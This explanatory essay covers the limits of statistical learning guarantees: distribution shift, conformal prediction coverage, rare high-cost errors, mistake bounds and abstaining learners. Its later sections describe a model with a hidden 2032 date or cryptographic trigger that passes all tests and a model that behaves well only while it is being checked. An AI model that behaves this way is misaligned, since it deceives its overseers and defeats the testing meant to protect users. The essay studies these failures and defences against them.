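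Shafer (2009), in *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, doubts that many problems have a D that stays fixed. He recalls that in 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz about predicting lifespans. If a young person had outlived an old one 1,000 times and the reverse had happened 500 times, Bernoulli would conclude that the first outcome was twice as probable. Leibniz answered that new diseases appear, and that no number of observed deaths limits what nature may do later. Shafer adds that statistical tests usually find that order matters in the datasets used to compare learning methods, so researchers shuffle the data first.

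Harman and Kulkarni reply that the assumption is close enough to the truth for some useful tasks, such as reading handwritten postal codes, and that the theory still works if conditions change slowly. Simple arithmetic supports this. If no group of cases becomes more than 1 percentage point more probable, and the correct labels stay the same, a rule's error rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point. But a new disease may appear suddenly, and a user needs reason to think a task is more like reading postal codes than like predicting deaths.

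Acting on a prediction can change the distribution D. In their review of the book *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) describe a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may be accurate, but if the government used it to justify a laundry policy, clean clothes would no longer indicate a low risk. The guarantee covered only the distribution before the policy. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson recommend inferring causes instead, which requires other methods and further assumptions.

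Critics also object that accurate prediction is different from truth. When there are few observations, Vapnik sometimes recommends fitting a simpler curve than the one known to be correct, because the simpler curve will predict better. A good guarantee is therefore no reason to believe that a network's internal account of the world is right. Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, argues that people also want induction to give them understanding. Davis, in *Review of Probably Approximate Correct, by Leslie Valiant*, notes that people have learned that "each animal belongs to one species", which is not a rule for labeling cases. Harman and Kulkarni concede the general point and say they never meant learning theory to cover all inductive reasoning.

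Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, argues that Hume's problem returns in the guarantee's requirement that the hypothesis class have a finite VC dimension. Zhao proves that no general procedure can determine whether a class meets this requirement if the class may be defined by any formula of ordinary arithmetic.

The classes that engineers use are usually known to have finite VC dimension. For example, a network with a billion parameters stored in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16 billion) rules, so its VC dimension is at most 16 billion. The practical difficulty is the size of this number. By the formula for finite classes, an error tolerance of 10% would require about 110 billion labeled examples.

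### Ninety percent on average

Even if D stays fixed and the sample was a good one, ε is an average over cases. *Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer helped develop, turns any model's prediction into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with, for example, 90% probability. That probability is also an average over cases.

1. The user collects 99 fresh labeled cases and gives each a score for how badly the model did on it. The score could be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
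2. The user sorts the scores and notes the 90th smallest.
3. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score would be no higher than that.

If the new case comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The probability that it is among the lowest 90, and that the set therefore contains the correct answer, is at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets will then be large.

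The 90% is an average over both the 99 calibration cases and the new case, so it does not guarantee 90% coverage for patients with a particular disease. If a disease affects 1% of patients, the sets could miss the correct diagnosis for every one of them and include it for 90.9% of everyone else, and the overall coverage would still be 90%.

Doctors can calibrate separately for a group they can identify before making the diagnosis, such as patients over 90, but not for groups nobody has thought of. Separate calibration at 90% coverage takes at least nine labeled cases from the group. If the group makes up 1% of patients, collecting nine cases takes about 900 random patients.

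Ideally, every individual case would have a 90% chance of coverage. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues explain in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2021) why no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution D. If cases never repeat, the sample contains nothing identical to the new case, and under some distribution that case has a different answer from all similar cases. A method that must work under every distribution therefore has to allow for almost any answer. When the prediction is a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, the intervals must be infinitely long on average.

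Barber and colleagues also consider a compromise that would guarantee 90% coverage for every group making up at least 1% of cases. Raising overall coverage to 99.9% achieves this, because even if all the remaining misses fell on one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. They show that no method can do much better without further assumptions, so the guarantee requires much larger prediction sets for everybody.

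### When a rare error does most of the harm

Averages are especially misleading when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose a bank's system makes an error that costs $20 to correct on 1% of payments, and approves a fraudulent transfer of $50 million once in a million payments. Averaged over all payments, the common errors cost 20 cents per payment and the fraudulent transfers cost $50 per payment. About one error in 10,000 is a fraudulent transfer, but these transfers account for 99.6% of the expected loss.

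Halving the common errors would improve the measured accuracy and save the bank 10 cents per payment. A test of 10,000 payments would have a 99% chance of missing the rare error.

Harman and Kulkarni point out that learning theory can minimize expected cost instead of error. The mathematics is almost the same, but the bounds grow with the largest possible cost. For a sample of 10,000 payments with possible losses of up to $50 million each, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that the true average loss per payment is at most $612,000 above the measured average. For a system like this, a low error rate gives very little reason to believe that the expected harm is low.

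### A single pivotal decision

Some guarantees don't assume that cases are drawn from a distribution. Suppose a learner considers the 59,049 possible rules that each list conditions on ten attributes, and one of these rules is always correct. The learner predicts each new label by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far, then finds out the correct label. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. It therefore makes at most 15 mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the cases.

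The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. The learner might classify a million cases correctly and then make its next mistake on the one that matters most. This is quite likely if that case is unusual, because the earlier cases may have included nothing similar enough to eliminate the rules that misclassify it.

Shafer describes a related result for forecasts. Someone who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast can give probabilities that pass statistical tests, however the weather turns out. Here too, the forecaster depends on feedback, which comes too late for an irreversible decision.

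### A model that waits for 2032

In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton describes a model that estimates the current year from its input. It behaves exactly as its developers want until its estimate reaches 2032, and then it does something completely different.

Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032, and no training or test input does. The model has the same training and test error as an otherwise identical model that always behaves well, however large the samples are. A PAC guarantee about it can be correct because the bad behavior has probability zero under D. In 2032, the probability of the trigger rises to almost 100%.

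Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but Hilton expects an intelligent model to notice other details that don't fit. He suggests randomizing what testers can't predict, such as the name of the president, so that at least some of the articles might be convincing. A cryptographic trigger is harder to deal with, because a model could react only to inputs for which a certain calculation gives a long string of zeros. The model can do the calculation quickly, but testers may have no feasible way of finding such an input. This is why he wants to look for the trigger inside the network.

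The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a similar puzzle about emeralds. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that time fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains why it is still better to predict green. If all emeralds are green, someone who keeps predicting a change to blue will never settle on the truth. Someone who predicts green will settle on it in either case, because they will change their prediction once they see a blue emerald.

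This is a good reason to predict green, but only if we can correct a wrong prediction before it does serious harm. When a model controls something important, its first wrong prediction may cause a disaster.

### Asking about the cases in dispute

One remedy is *active learning*, in which the learner chooses cases on which the surviving rules disagree and asks for their labels. In the ten-attribute example, a learner that has seen one mammal can change the animal's attributes one at a time and ask each time whether it would still be a mammal. Ten answers identify the correct rule exactly, whereas 140 random examples guaranteed only an error of at most 10%.

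The questions can be hard for an expert to answer, because they may describe animals that don't exist and the expert's judgment comes from ordinary ones. According to Schrier, Valiant distrusts philosophical thought experiments for the same reason.

Active learning is also inefficient at ruling out isolated exceptions. Suppose H contains one good rule and a million others, each differing from it on a different single case. If the good rule is correct, each question eliminates only one of the others, so the learner needs a million questions. Hidden triggers pose the same problem, and testers may also be unable to write down the question that would reveal one.

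### Saying "I don't know"

A more cautious learner predicts only when all the surviving rules agree, and otherwise abstains and waits for the label. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh named this approach *knows what it knows* learning in 2008. As long as H contains the correct rule and the labels are right, the learner's predictions are never wrong, even on a pivotal case. If H contains both "behave well" and "behave well until 2032", the learner will abstain when 2032 arrives.

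The drawback is the number of abstentions. With ten attributes, an unfavorable order of cases can make the learner abstain on nearly all of the 1,024 possible combinations. With thirty attributes, it might abstain more than a billion times, while the majority vote would make at most 47 mistakes. If H allows a separate exception for every case, the learner has to abstain on every case it has not seen.

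Restricting H reduces abstentions but may exclude the correct rule, and the learner can then be confidently wrong. Abstaining also requires a safe alternative. A doctor can order another test, but a self-driving car that stops in traffic whenever it abstains creates a new danger. The model in Hilton's example would not abstain by itself, because it has only one rule and follows it. Someone would have to compare it with other models that behave differently in 2032.

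### Limiting the stakes

Developers can also limit how much depends on any one decision. If the bank requires a person to approve every transfer above $10,000, the system's rare error costs an average of at most 1 cent per payment instead of $50. The bank doesn't need to know what causes the error. But it has to pay people to review large transfers, and it loses much of the benefit of automating them.

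This calculation assumes that failures are spread out. A trigger such as a date could make every copy of the system fail on the same day, and a million payments of $10,000 would total $10 billion. The bank would also need a limit on the daily total, and someone able to stop the system before it reaches that limit. Some decisions, such as launching a weapon, can't be divided into small ones.

### Whether simplicity makes such failures unlikely

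Some researchers think deep networks are unlikely to contain such triggers because training favors simple rules. "Behave well until 2032" takes longer to describe than "behave well". If each additional bit halves a rule's weight, as in a compression bound, an exception that takes 30 bits to describe makes a rule about a billion times less likely.

This is a good reason not to expect one particular, arbitrary trigger. It is a weaker reason not to expect any trigger at all, because there are about a billion different 30-bit exceptions, and together they can have as much weight as the plain rule. Most of them would probably be harmless. An exception may also take fewer bits than it seems to. If a model already keeps track of the date, making its behavior depend on the date might take only five more bits, which would give that exception 1/32 of the plain rule's weight.

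Domingos objects more generally that arguments from short descriptions are circular. People choose which rules get short descriptions, so if the short ones turn out to be accurate, their accuracy comes from that choice rather than from simplicity itself. What is simple for a network may also differ from what is simple for a person. Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity, arguing that a learner needs one to guarantee that training error is close to true error. But his argument avoids assuming that the truth is simple, and the guarantee covers only cases drawn from D.

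The argument from simplicity is least reassuring about triggers that serve a purpose. If developers reward a model whenever its behavior looks good to them, the rule "behave well only when someone is checking" earns the same rewards as "always behave well", and it may not be much more complicated for a model that has learned to recognize tests. Such a model could start behaving badly in 2032 simply because it takes the date as a sign that the checking has stopped.
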